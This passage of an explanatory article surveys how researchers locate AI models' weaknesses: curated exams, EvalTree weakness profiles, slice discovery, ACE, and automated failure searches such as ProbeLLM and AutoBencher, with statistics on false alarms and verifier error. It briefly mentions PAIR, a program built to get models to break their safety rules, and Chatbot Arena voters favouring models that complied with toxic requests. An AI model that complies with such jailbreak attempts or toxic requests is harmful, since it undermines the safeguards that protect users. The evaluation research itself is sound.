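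The 73% partly reflects the make-up of the exam, which has 79 families with pictures and 57 with text only. If prompts with pictures were no harder than text-only prompts, they would account for 58% of the errors. If every perception error came from a prompt with a picture and every other error from a text-only prompt, then prompts with pictures caused errors at about twice the rate of the others. The true ratio is higher if models also made reasoning mistakes about pictures they had seen correctly.

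Users can choose how long many current models reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A plausible explanation is that a model can recheck a chain of symbols, while its reasoning about a picture depends on what it first perceived. If it saw a white letter as blue, reasoning for longer won't necessarily correct the mistake.

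This result makes the choice of reasoning setting important when comparing models. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the published scores belong to particular reasoning settings, and the ranking could change with different ones. A low score on text may mean only that the model didn't reason for long enough, but that explanation is less likely for a low score on pictures.

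### A private exam and a public contest

The researchers published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train on the answers. This also prevents outsiders from checking four-fifths of the exam for ambiguous questions. Even simple questions can be ambiguous. The coffee-mug question, for example, asks about mugs "in the forefront", and the right count depends on which mugs a reader includes. The human raters provide some protection, since they should have disagreed about a badly ambiguous seed, but a seed could be kept even if one rater dissented.

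Small errors by the verifier matter too. If it wrongly rejected one correct response in 200, at random, a model that never made a mistake would score 0.995¹⁶, or about 92%, which is almost exactly the best published score. The real verifier's mistakes, if it makes any, would probably cluster on awkwardly phrased answers and lower the score less, but grading still has to be very accurate for a gap of a few points to be meaningful.

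Sampling error is another reason not to read much into small gaps. Kelly and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing random sets of families from the exam and recalculating the scores. They drew whole families because the four prompts in a family are related, so treating them as 544 separate questions would make the results look more precise than they are. By a simple approximation, a score of 92.4% across 136 families is uncertain by up to about 4.5 points either way.

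A single company chose the questions, ran the models and reported the results. The results show no obvious sign that it favoured its own products, as two OpenAI models finished ahead of Google's best. The choice of panel could still affect the ranking, because a seed question qualified if one of the panel's five models, all older than GPT-6.2 Astra, got it wrong. Because the questions were chosen for having caused errors, the scores don't measure how models perform on easy questions in general.

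The panel will become more dated as models improve, so Google is asking the public for new questions. It launched a contest alongside the exam on Kaggle, its data-science competition website, and is accepting entries until 15 December 2026. Entrants submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and the best may shape future versions of the exam. The prizes are worth $50,000, a tenth of the fund for Humanity's Last Exam, and Rojas reports that they are Kaggle merchandise, not cash.

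## How is a model's weak area located before tests are written for it?

Kelly and colleagues found weak areas by collecting mistakes that people had posted online. A tester can also start from benchmark results, which record thousands of right and wrong answers. Grouped by topic, these results may show that a model is good at counting arrangements and bad at trigonometry, which a total score doesn't reveal. The tester has to decide which questions belong together and whether a low score on a group reflects a real weakness or chance.

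### Sorting a benchmark by skill

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns a model's benchmark results into a *weakness profile*, a list of skills the model is bad at. For example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was tested on MATH, a set of competition problems. It solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

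The method first arranges the benchmark's questions in a tree:

1. A language model reads each question and its solution, and writes a short phrase describing the skill required, without the specifics of the question.
2. A second model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into two to ten groups with similar embeddings, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly. It then divides each group in the same way, and continues until no useful division remains.
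4. A language model names each group by summarising the names of the groups inside it.

The program then works down from the top of the tree, looking for branches where accuracy is reliably low. The user sets a threshold τ. For a branch with n questions, of which the model got c right, the program calculates the chance of doing that badly if the true accuracy were τ:

p = Σ C(n, i) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to c.

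A branch counts as weak if p is below 5%. The program reports a weak branch only if every sub-branch with at least 20 questions is also weak. Otherwise, it searches further down that branch. If a model is bad at algebra only because it is bad at abstract algebra, the profile should list abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

Checking a profile requires knowing the model's true weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues simulated a model with ten weaknesses they chose. In one version, it had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, 14% if the question involved one of the weaknesses, and 2.8% if it involved two. They compared EvalTree with two older methods, TextDiff and QualEval. TextDiff gives a language model 50 failures and 50 successes and prompts it to describe the weaknesses, while QualEval sorts the questions into a flat list of 20 skills. Each method reported ten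 weaknesses.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Precision measures how much of each reported area belongs to a real weakness, and recall measures how much of the real weaknesses the reported areas cover. The older methods had high recall because they reported broad areas. One of the planted weaknesses was using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree reported the formulas, while QualEval reported linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. Precision matters more to a test writer, because an overly broad area leads them to waste questions on things the model can do.

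### Using the profile to write new questions

Zeng and colleagues used their profiles to generate new questions for training, not testing. They found nine weak areas in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a generator write 128 questions about them, and trained the model on those questions. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when it was trained on 128 questions written from a general description of mathematical reasoning.

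This is good evidence that the profile was useful, but it doesn't show that the model failed the new questions. Zeng and colleagues came closer to showing this in a different experiment, where they sorted unseen questions into the branches of the tree. Accuracy on the questions that fell in weak branches was generally below the threshold, even when the tree was built from MATH and the unseen questions came from a separate set of college mathematics. A generator that writes similar questions for a weak branch should therefore find failures at a higher rate than one that writes about mathematics in general. *FailureScope* (2026) uses profiles this way, with 1,098 generated tasks aimed at 15 clusters.

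A low score can also come from a fault in the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. In a branch that EvalTree had labeled as inclusive and ethical communication, two small models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied.

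### Weaknesses that appear by chance

A program that examines hundreds of groups will find some with low scores even if the model has no weak areas. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering every question in a benchmark correctly. The probability that it gets 15 or fewer right in a random group of 20 is

Σ C(20, i) 0.9ⁱ 0.1²⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 4.3%, summed from i = 0 to 15.

In a search over 500 such groups, about 22 (500 × 0.043) would be expected to score 75% or less. All of these would pass EvalTree's test with τ at 90%, and a language model can give each one a plausible name.

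Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for the number of tests, and leave the user to allow for it when choosing τ. Lowering τ to 80% cuts the expected number of false alarms to about 0.2, because a group of 20 questions then counts as weak only if the model answers 12 or fewer correctly. But it also misses more real weaknesses. If the model's true accuracy on some skill is 75%, a group of 20 questions has a 59% chance of being flagged as weak at the higher threshold and only a 10% chance at the lower one.

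A better approach is to keep the sensitive search and retest the groups it finds on new questions. If the tester gives each of the 22 groups 20 new questions, about one group will score 75% or less again. With 100 new questions, a group with no real weakness has less than one chance in 50,000 of scoring that low. New test cases can serve as these questions if the tester counts the model's correct answers as well as its failures.

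The second test needs a correction if there are many groups. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) describes two standards, the *familywise error rate*, which is the chance of even one false alarm, and the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false alarms among the groups reported. To keep the familywise error rate below 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With 500 groups, each p-value must be below 0.01%, so a group of 20 would need 11 or fewer correct answers to meet that threshold.

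The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the second. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and reports the first k groups, where k is the largest number for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q,

m is the number of groups and q is the share of false alarms the tester will accept. With 500 groups and q at 10%, a group with 15 correct answers out of 20 would count only if at least 216 groups had done as badly.

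*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that a model treats it well, so it is enough to limit the share of flags that are false. The same reasoning suits test writers, because a false flag wastes only a few questions. *SubROC* (2025), which finds groups on which a yes-or-no classifier does badly, combines the remedies: it searches one part of the data, tests the findings on the other part against 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, and applies a stricter correction that remains valid when groups overlap.

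### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers call a group of similar inputs a *slice*, and the search for slices with many errors *slice discovery*. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warned that many slices in a small sample look bad by chance. It used tabular data, where the columns provide ready-made groups. Later methods grouped photographs, which have no columns, by their embeddings.

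*The Spotlight* (2021) found groups of related inputs on which a model did badly, without needing labels for demographics, topics or genres. *Domino* (2022) used embeddings that put pictures and text in the same space, so it could describe the groups in words. Unlike EvalTree, it also used the model's errors to form the groups. Testing on fresh data is therefore even more important, because the model will naturally score badly on a group formed around its errors when tested on the same data.

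Two studies checked what these methods found. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* trained classifiers on synthetic pictures to give them known blind spots, then tested which of several methods found those blind spots. The methods' performance depended on how many blind spots a classifier had and on the features that defined them. Zeng and colleagues applied the same idea using a simulated model, without the training.

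*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) examined whether people could make sense of the slices. Different people formed different hypotheses from the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the pictures in a slice, the classifier did not necessarily do badly on all pictures of that kind. If most of the pictures show dogs on snow, for example, the classifier might be failing because the dogs are small. The name of a group is therefore a hypothesis, and a tester should check it with new cases that fit the name. The names in EvalTree's profiles are also hypotheses and should be checked in the same way.

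### Testing some skills and estimating the rest

EvalTree needs the model's result on every question in the benchmark. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) introduces ACE, a method that reduces the amount of testing by evaluating a model on some skills and estimating its scores on the others. First, a strong language model divides a subject into areas and skills, writes questions for each skill, solves them and checks the solutions. In the paper's first experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini produced 78 mathematical skills with about 109 questions each.

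ACE converts the description of each skill into an embedding and compresses it to two numbers, so that every skill is a point on a map. It tests the target on two skills chosen at random. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that here assumes nearby points have similar scores, then estimates the target's score on every other skill, together with the uncertainty of each estimate. The next skill to test is the one expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most:

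x* = argminₓ Σ Var[f(z) | results so far, plus a result for x], summed over the untested skills z,

where f(z) is the target's score on skill z. ACE tests the target on that skill, updates its estimates and repeats. A simpler rule, which picks the skill with the most uncertain estimate, reduced the errors about as well but the uncertainty more slowly.

In an October 2025 revision, Afkanpour and colleagues used 433 skills and 11,800 questions. After testing fewer than half of the skills, ACE came within a root mean squared error of 0.01 of exhaustive evaluation, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

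A small average error can hide a blind spot. ACE assumes that a model does about equally well on related skills, but a blind spot is often an exception. If ACE never tests the exceptional skill, its estimate for that skill will probably be too high. ACE also chooses which skills to test by how uncertain its estimates are, not by how likely the model is to fail. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a different rule for finding a model's strengths, which a tester could reverse to look for weaknesses.

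Very low scores on generated questions also need checking. On Stirling numbers of the second kind, which count the ways to divide a set into a given number of groups, the best of five models scored 17% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2%. These numbers have a standard formula, so the questions or the grading may be at fault. Afkanpour and colleagues manually checked 180 generated solutions to questions on other skills. Eight were wrong. The automatic check had caught seven of them but had also rejected 14 correct solutions.

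### Newer profiles and lists of errors

A model can score poorly on a group of questions simply because they are hard. *TIDE* (2026) separates questions that are hard for every model from those that reveal a weakness in a particular one, and criticises methods that look only at failures because they confuse the two. Comparing models can't reveal a blind spot that they all share. Finding one requires a comparison with people, such as the one in *Humanity's First Exam*.

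Other work deals with questions that need several skills, such as the neon sign question in Humanity's First Exam. *SkillEval* (2026) records which skills each question needs and uses methods from educational testing to estimate a model's level on each skill from its whole pattern of right and wrong answers. *CRAFT* (2026) instead labels the skill behind each criterion in a marking scheme, so a response can reveal a weakness in one skill even if it meets the other criteria.

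An error taxonomy sorts failures by what went wrong, regardless of subject. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) built one from the results of 83 models on 35 datasets. The taxonomy highlights two neglected errors, omitting required details and misinterpreting the question. Both are convenient for test writers, who can ask for an answer with several required parts on almost any topic.

Percentages can make the categories look more reliable than they are. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that researchers choose the categories, and that nobody has independently measured how well they match the underlying failure modes. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a judge model classified the failures of twelve models in eleven languages, and one category, "Collapse", appeared to dominate everywhere. But categories overlapped on 50.1% of failures, so a ranking of causes could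 depend heavily on how the judge handled the overlap. Two translations had also lost a clause that the problem depended on, and the judge recorded a reasoning failure when models solved the problem as translated. The paper recommends establishing that a category is reliable before comparing its frequency across models, and says that the necessary checks require few resources.

### Weaknesses that no existing question touches

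*The Spotlight* cautions that its method can show that a model has a systematic error, but not that it has none. The same is true of any method that starts from a fixed set of questions. For example, the models that Fascendini and colleagues tested did far worse on altered versions of famous riddles than on the originals, so a profile based only on the originals could list riddles as a strength.

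Adding the altered egg riddle to the benchmark might not be enough to reveal the weakness. EvalTree labels each question by the skill needed to solve it, which here is subtraction, so the failure could be hidden among hundreds of arithmetic problems that the model gets right. Huang and colleagues group failures by the error instead, which is more likely to put the egg riddle with the black dog example.

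Some researchers measure gaps in benchmark coverage directly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for gaps in benchmarks as well as in models. For WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it counts between 37 and 51 gaps in each of seven categories, including domain knowledge and problem-solving. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, a system that rates tasks by their demands on 18 dimensions, such as attention and reasoning. Its developers found that benchmarks often test abilities they weren't designed to test.

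A generator can fill some of these gaps by proposing skills itself, as ACE's does. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) had one model invent open-ended tasks for another model or for itself, and reports that this revealed thousands of capabilities and surprising failures. A list of skills written in advance would still be unlikely to include "famous riddles with one word changed". A program has to try questions on the target and follow up the unexpected failures to find a weakness that nobody has named.

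## How does an automated search find questions that a model gets wrong?

An automated search gives the target model a question, records whether the answer is wrong, and uses the result to choose the next question. This feedback matters because the generator starts without information about which questions are hard for the target. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) found in *AutoBencher* that without feedback, their generator tended to propose well-known topics, which made the questions too easy.

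*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early general-purpose search modelled on school exams. A language model divides a task such as mathematics into topics and writes five questions on each. A judge model scores the target's answers out of ten, and the questions with the lowest-scoring answers guide the next ones. Another model reads the failures and suggests topics missing from the original list. Claude 3 Sonnet failed 31% of the questions, and the much weaker Llama 2 7B failed 69%.

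According to Huang and colleagues, earlier searches had no principled way to divide a limited number of questions between a promising area and an unexplored one. They built ProbeLLM to provide one.

### Spreading a limited budget

ProbeLLM has a fixed budget, 100 questions per seed benchmark in the main experiments. It aims to find many failure modes, with enough examples of each to show what is going wrong. If a search finds K modes containing n₁, n₂, …, n_K failure cases, one measure of its success is

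U = Σ min(nₖ, m), summed from k = 1 to K,

where m is the number of examples after which more of the same add nothing. Suppose m is 5. Twenty failures in a single mode are worth only 5, while five failures in each of four modes are worth 20.

The program can't calculate U during the search because it sorts the failures into modes only at the end. Until then it counts failures whether or not they are of a new kind, so any variety has to come from how it writes questions.

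The method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which game-playing programs use to decide which moves to analyze further. Each point in the tree is a question that the target has already answered. The first points are benchmark questions that the target got wrong. Each later question is placed below the one that the generator started from, so a branch contains a question and all the questions derived from it.

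The search uses two trees of questions, *Macro* for moving to neglected topics and *Micro* for varying an existing question. At each step, the program picks a tree, moves down it to a question with room for another descendant, and has the generator write one. After the target model answers, the program updates its counts for every branch on the path, so a wrong answer several levels down makes it more likely to explore that whole branch again.

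### Choosing which branch to follow

At each fork, the program takes the branch with the highest score:

score = E / N + β √(ln P / N).

N is the number of questions the program has added to the branch, E is the number of those the target got wrong, and P is the number of visits to the parent. The first term is the branch's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for branches with few questions, scaled by the exploration weight β. Statisticians developed rules of this kind, called *upper confidence bounds*, for problems like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

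Suppose the parent has had 20 visits and β is 0.5. One branch has produced 6 failures in 10 tries, and another has produced 1 in 2. Their scores are

0.6 + 0.5 √(ln 20 / 10) ≈ 0.87 and 0.5 + 0.5 √(ln 20 / 2) ≈ 1.11.

The program chooses the second branch despite its lower failure rate, because two tries are too few to estimate that rate well. If the target answers the next question correctly, the second branch falls to 1 failure in 3 and its score drops to about 0.84. The first branch then scores about 0.88, so the program goes back to it. If the target answers incorrectly instead, the second branch's score rises to about 1.17.

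If β had been zero, the program would have stayed with the first branch and might never have returned to the second. In this example, any β above about 0.15 changes the first choice.

Huang and colleagues argue that the average shortfall compared with always following the best branch shrinks to zero as the budget grows. This is reassuring for a very long search, but it guarantees little for one that stops after 100 questions.

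### Writing a question and finding its answer

To write a Macro question, the program turns the questions it has already asked into embeddings, clusters them and gives the generator the most central question from each cluster. The generator then has to write about something else. After the altered egg riddle, for example, it might write a question about database design. For a Micro question, the generator is given one question and changes a detail, such as a name or a quantity. It might replace the eggs in the riddle with apples.

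Micro questions are meant to show whether a failure recurs. Huang and colleagues point out that if each variant has at least a chance p of causing another failure, and the variants are independent, then n variants will produce at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

or more. At p = 30%, five variants have an 83% chance of producing a second failure. But a target that fails 30% of all the generator's questions, for unrelated reasons, would produce a second failure just as often. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of a failure mode, unless the variants fail clearly more often than other questions do.

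The generator can search the web and run Python code to write the question and establish the reference answer. If its code crashes, it sees the error message and can try again up to three times. If those attempts also fail, the program discards the question without counting it toward the budget. In the experiments, the generator mostly used Python when writing questions and a more even mix of Python and web searches when answering them. Questions made with these tools exposed failures more effectively than simple rewordings.

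Tools also make it easy to write questions that are hard for uninteresting reasons. One group of failures involved long chains of operations on 32-bit numbers, where one small early slip makes the final value wrong. A program does such a calculation instantly, but a target model that can't run one has to work through each step. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam gave low marks to long calculations for this reason.

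The verifier in these experiments was GPT-5.2. Its task is simpler than judging an essay because ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer.

### Using successes to describe a failure

When the search ends, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong response differs from its reference answer. The program adds this description to the question before computing an embedding, so the embedding reflects the error as well as the topic. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, then finds dense groups of embeddings and leaves out isolated cases.

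To describe each group of failures, a language model receives a few examples from the centre of the group, which show the typical error, and a few from the edge. With each example from the edge, it receives the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. These correctly answered questions make it less likely to describe the weakness too broadly.

One group involved database design. In Huang and colleagues' example, the target had to design a library database in which nobody would need to correct the same fact in two places. It created a separate table for authors but also kept an author column in the table of books, so a change to an author's name could leave the two inconsistent. According to the group's description, the target makes such errors because it copies common templates without checking them against the rules of good design. The claim about copying is a guess,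 since the evidence consists only of the target's responses.

### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with GPT-5.2 as the generator. The seed questions came from five benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%.

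| Target | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 71% | 90% | 75% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 43% | 46% | 41% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 31% | 32% | 46% | 40% |

Test cases cost less than $0.10 each on average, for every benchmark and both kinds of search. Even if the target model fails only 30% of them, each failure costs at most about $0.33 to find, not counting the cost of checking it.

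On Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM's error rate averaged 80% across the five benchmarks, against 50% for AutoDetect and 41% for PAIR, a program designed to get models to break their safety rules. The comparison is limited, though, because Huang and colleagues wrote their own versions of both earlier methods and restricted each to a few rounds. They also describe PAIR as only a reference point because it has a different purpose. The systems differ in their tools and prompts as well as in how they choose the next question, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of the tree search.

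ProbeLLM also found more groups of failures than the existing benchmarks did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors formed 2 groups on the benchmarks and 11 on ProbeLLM's questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 4 and 19. When Huang and colleagues clustered equal numbers of failures from the two sources together, few of the groups contained failures from both.

They take this as evidence that ProbeLLM uncovers failure modes that static benchmarks miss. That may well be true, but the way the program writes questions could produce the same pattern. Ten variants of one question have similar embeddings and will tend to form a tight group, even if the error behind them also occurs elsewhere. Generated questions may also differ in style from benchmark questions, which would put the two in separate groups. A better test would be to write new questions from each group's description and see whether the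 target model fails them.

A large share of the failures belonged to no group. Huang and colleagues call this share the *noise rate*, although it measures isolated failures, not invalid questions. It ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Llama 3.1 8B it was 37.0%, compared with 60.9% using AutoDetect and 77.2% using PAIR.

Many of the 12 targets were much weaker than GPT-5.2, which wrote the questions, judged the answers and had tools. The results therefore don't show whether a search still works when the target is as capable as the generator. The generator would then have to write harder questions, and its reference answers would be more likely to be wrong.

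### Searching over topics

AutoBencher searches for topics rather than individual questions. Each topic is a short description, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", from which the generator can write any number of questions. This makes the results easier to interpret, because each low score is for a named topic.

Li and colleagues score each description by testing several models on its questions:

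J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separation.

*Difficulty* is the error rate of the best model. *Separation* is how far the models' scores lie from their average. *Novelty* is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores predicted from older benchmarks. A topic on which every model performs as expected therefore has little novelty, even if it is hard.

Suppose models A, B and C score 50%, 60% and 40% on a new topic, although older benchmarks predict the order A, B, C. The best model gets 40% wrong, so difficulty is 0.4. The scores lie an average of 6.7 points from their mean, so separation is 0.067. A and B have swapped places, so the Spearman rank correlation is 0.5 and novelty is 0.5. With Li and colleagues' weights, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10, the topic scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.67 = 1.57.

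AutoBencher also requires that a topic be important, because it would be easy to make questions hard by asking about obscure subjects. For factual subjects, the relevant Wikipedia article had to have at least 500,000 views.

Li and colleagues gave the generator *privileged information* that the target didn't have, so that it could write questions harder than it could answer unaided. For history, economics and science, this was a set of Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, the generator wrote Python code to compute each answer. For non-English questions, it wrote the question in English and used a translation system. The privileged information also makes the reference answers more reliable.

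The search runs for eight rounds. In each round, the generator proposes five descriptions and writes 50 questions on each, and one target model answers them. The generator then receives every description so far with the target's accuracy, for example 90% on important events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, and has to propose harder ones. Measuring novelty and separation requires results from all the models, so the program uses these criteria only at the end, to choose among the collected descriptions. It then writes a larger set of questions on the chosen description. A run cost about $15.

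Feedback from earlier rounds helped the generator produce questions that models got wrong more often. On existing history benchmarks, the best model got 10% of the questions wrong. The figure was 26% when the generator tried to propose hard, varied and important topics without feedback, and 44% with feedback. In economics, the figures were 6%, 21% and 32%.

Novelty is the part of the objective most closely related to blind spots, because it rewards results that a model's general ability doesn't predict. For example, Google's Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on existing economics benchmarks but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat 3.5, a much smaller model, rose from eighth to second.

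### Following errors through an encyclopedia

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, wanted to find facts that a model doesn't know without testing it on the whole of Wikipedia. Their version contained 7.1 million articles and 28.8 million paragraphs. Their method, Stochastic Error Ascent, assumes that a model which fails on one paragraph is more likely to fail on similar ones:

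1. The program picks 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad categories.
2. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them, which gives 25 questions per paragraph. The rewordings reduce the chance that one odd phrasing causes the failure.
3. If the target gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a *source error*.
4. The program looks for articles whose summaries resemble the source errors, and then for the 50 most similar paragraphs within those articles. It picks 40 of the paragraphs it has found at random and tests the target on them.
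5. It repeats the process from the new source errors until the budget runs out.

The program also records which source errors led to which others. For each source, it averages the target's error rate over all the paragraphs that descend from it, and drops the source if the average is below 50%. If a paragraph about a medieval battle leads to three others with error rates of 70%, 40% and 30%, the average is 47% and the program stops searching near that paragraph.

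This rule does a similar job to ProbeLLM's score, but it has no bonus for unexplored areas, so after the first batch the search moves only towards material that resembles past failures. The random choice of 40 paragraphs adds a little variety, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting set affects what the search finds.

The parts of the method were tested separately on four models. When the program chose paragraphs at random, the overall error rate barely rose during the search. Following similar paragraphs raised it, and dropping unproductive sources raised it further. These tests are better evidence that the search itself works than a comparison with another system would be, because the generator and source material stayed the same.

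Across all the models tested, the average error rate was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher on the same number of questions. AutoBencher also has to weigh novelty and separation, so a method that searches only for errors should find more of them. The method also found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery on the same budget, but that ratio compares failed paragraphs for one method with failed open-ended tasks for the other.

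Writing 20,000 questions cost about $30. Having the target model answer them cost from 35 cents for GPT-4o mini to $48 for DeepSeek R1, which produced far more text before each answer.

The method is well suited to finding gaps in knowledge, but it measures the similarity of paragraphs by their topic, so it would be poor at finding a failure mode that occurs across topics, such as the one behind the altered riddles. Many of the gaps it finds may also concern obscure facts that nobody expected the model to know.

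### Checking the questions

All four searches depend on a model's reference answers, and the researchers had people check a sample in each case.

| Search | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect (Cheng and colleagues) | Three annotators | 87.3% of reference answers correct |
| AutoBencher (Li and colleagues) | Mechanical Turk workers | About 95% correct |
| Stochastic Error Ascent (Song and colleagues) | Five students | All 1,000 answers matched the source paragraph |
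| ProbeLLM (Huang and colleagues) | Five students | 93.6% correct; 96.4% of questions unambiguous |

GPT-4 wrote AutoDetect's reference answers, with no document or calculation to support them. The later methods gave the generator sources or tools, which probably explains much of their advantage, although the samples and standards differ.

The perfect score for Stochastic Error Ascent measures something narrower than the other scores. The students checked that each answer appeared in the paragraph and was correct according to it. This doesn't show that the question makes sense without the paragraph, which the target can't see.

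One of AutoBencher's published examples asks what major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production. The reference answer is that it cut the manpower needed to run a factory. That may match the source article, but cheaper goods or faster production would also be defensible answers. Whether a model that gave one of them would be marked wrong depends on the verifier.

People also checked a sample of the ProbeLLM verifier's judgments and agreed with all of them, so the verifier seems to be reliable when the reference answer is correct. The reference answers are less reliable. A wrong one usually causes a correct response to be counted as a failure, so wrong reference answers will be more common among the failures than among the questions as a whole.

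### Searches against stronger models

Huang and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 as a target. It got 32% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% wrong when they were written by Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker and older model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 8B also did worse on Llama's questions than on Claude's.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the method works with different generators and exposes more failures with stronger ones. These numbers don't support the claim about stronger generators, since the weaker one, Llama, produced the higher error rates. Llama may have happened to choose harder topics, but more likely it wrote more ambiguous questions and more wrong reference answers. A human check of Llama's questions separately would show whether it did.

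A search with a more practical purpose found far fewer failures. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. They wanted questions that a participant might ask, so the program rejected any that sounded like exam questions or contained too many conditions. GPT-5.2-chat gave a poor answer to 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 to 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to 15.3%.

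The program uses almost the same formula as ProbeLLM to choose its next question, but its branches are kinds of reasoning, such as putting events in order or remembering who said what. A near miss counts as half a failure. If ten questions about the order of events have produced one failure and two near misses, the program treats the failure rate as 20%. This helps when failures are rare, because the search would otherwise have little information to guide it.

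One model plans the search from these results without seeing the transcript, and another reads the transcript and writes the questions. The verifier sees the transcript, the question and the answer, but not the reason for asking, so the planner's expectation of a failure can't sway it. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

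In a direct comparison, the adaptive search found failures with 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% for random probing. Together with the similar experiment by Song and colleagues, this is good evidence that feedback helps. Khairy and colleagues sorted the failures into eight categories, and more than 60% involved overconfident paraphrases, quantities that the transcript didn't support, or remarks credited to the wrong speaker.

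The verifier's mistakes matter more when yields are low. On a separate test set, 85% of the answers it flagged were real failures, and it caught 81% of all failures. But that set included many weak or deliberately damaged answers. When about 95% of answers are good, even a small rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the reported failures, so the share of flagged answers that are real failures could be well below 85% for GPT-5.2-chat. The verifier, planner and question writer were also all GPT-5.2, a close relative of the strongest target, so they might share some of that target's mistakes.

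The difference between 5.2% and ProbeLLM's roughly 30% doesn't show that one search is better. ProbeLLM's questions could cover anything from bit operations to spectroscopy, while the meeting questions had to be natural and the target model was given the transcript. The meeting failures are rarer but probably more useful to someone who runs a meeting assistant.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that are too hard for people to check in full. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote mathematics questions for one another. A question counted only if no other model showed that its author's answer was wrong or that the question was badly posed. The models critiquing a question had to point to a specific error, for example by giving a counterexample. A panel of models judged each objection, and people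 decided when the panel's members disagreed.

This procedure checks the reference answer and discards questions that their own generator gets wrong. An answer that passes may still be false, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge, because the critics may all have missed the error. The procedure also requires many more model calls per question than a search that accepts the generator's answers unchecked.

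These methods all leave the question generator unchanged, so it doesn't get better at finding failures from one search to the next. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) instead trains the generator on the target model's mistakes.

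## Can a model be trained to write questions that another model fails?

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its outputs with a number called a *reward* and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Here, the generator writes a question, the target model answers it, a verifier marks the answer, and the generator receives a reward if the answer is wrong. The searches in the previous section also use the target's mistakes, but they keep the results in a tree or a prompt. Training changes the generator itself, so it can then write hard questions about new material without another search.

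A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the generator write several alternatives and compares the reward R for each with the rest of the group:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose four questions about the same photograph earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the first question and −0.58 for the others. Training then makes questions like the first more likely. If all four earn the same reward, A is zero for each and the generator learns nothing from them.

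### Rewarding failures without rewarding bad questions

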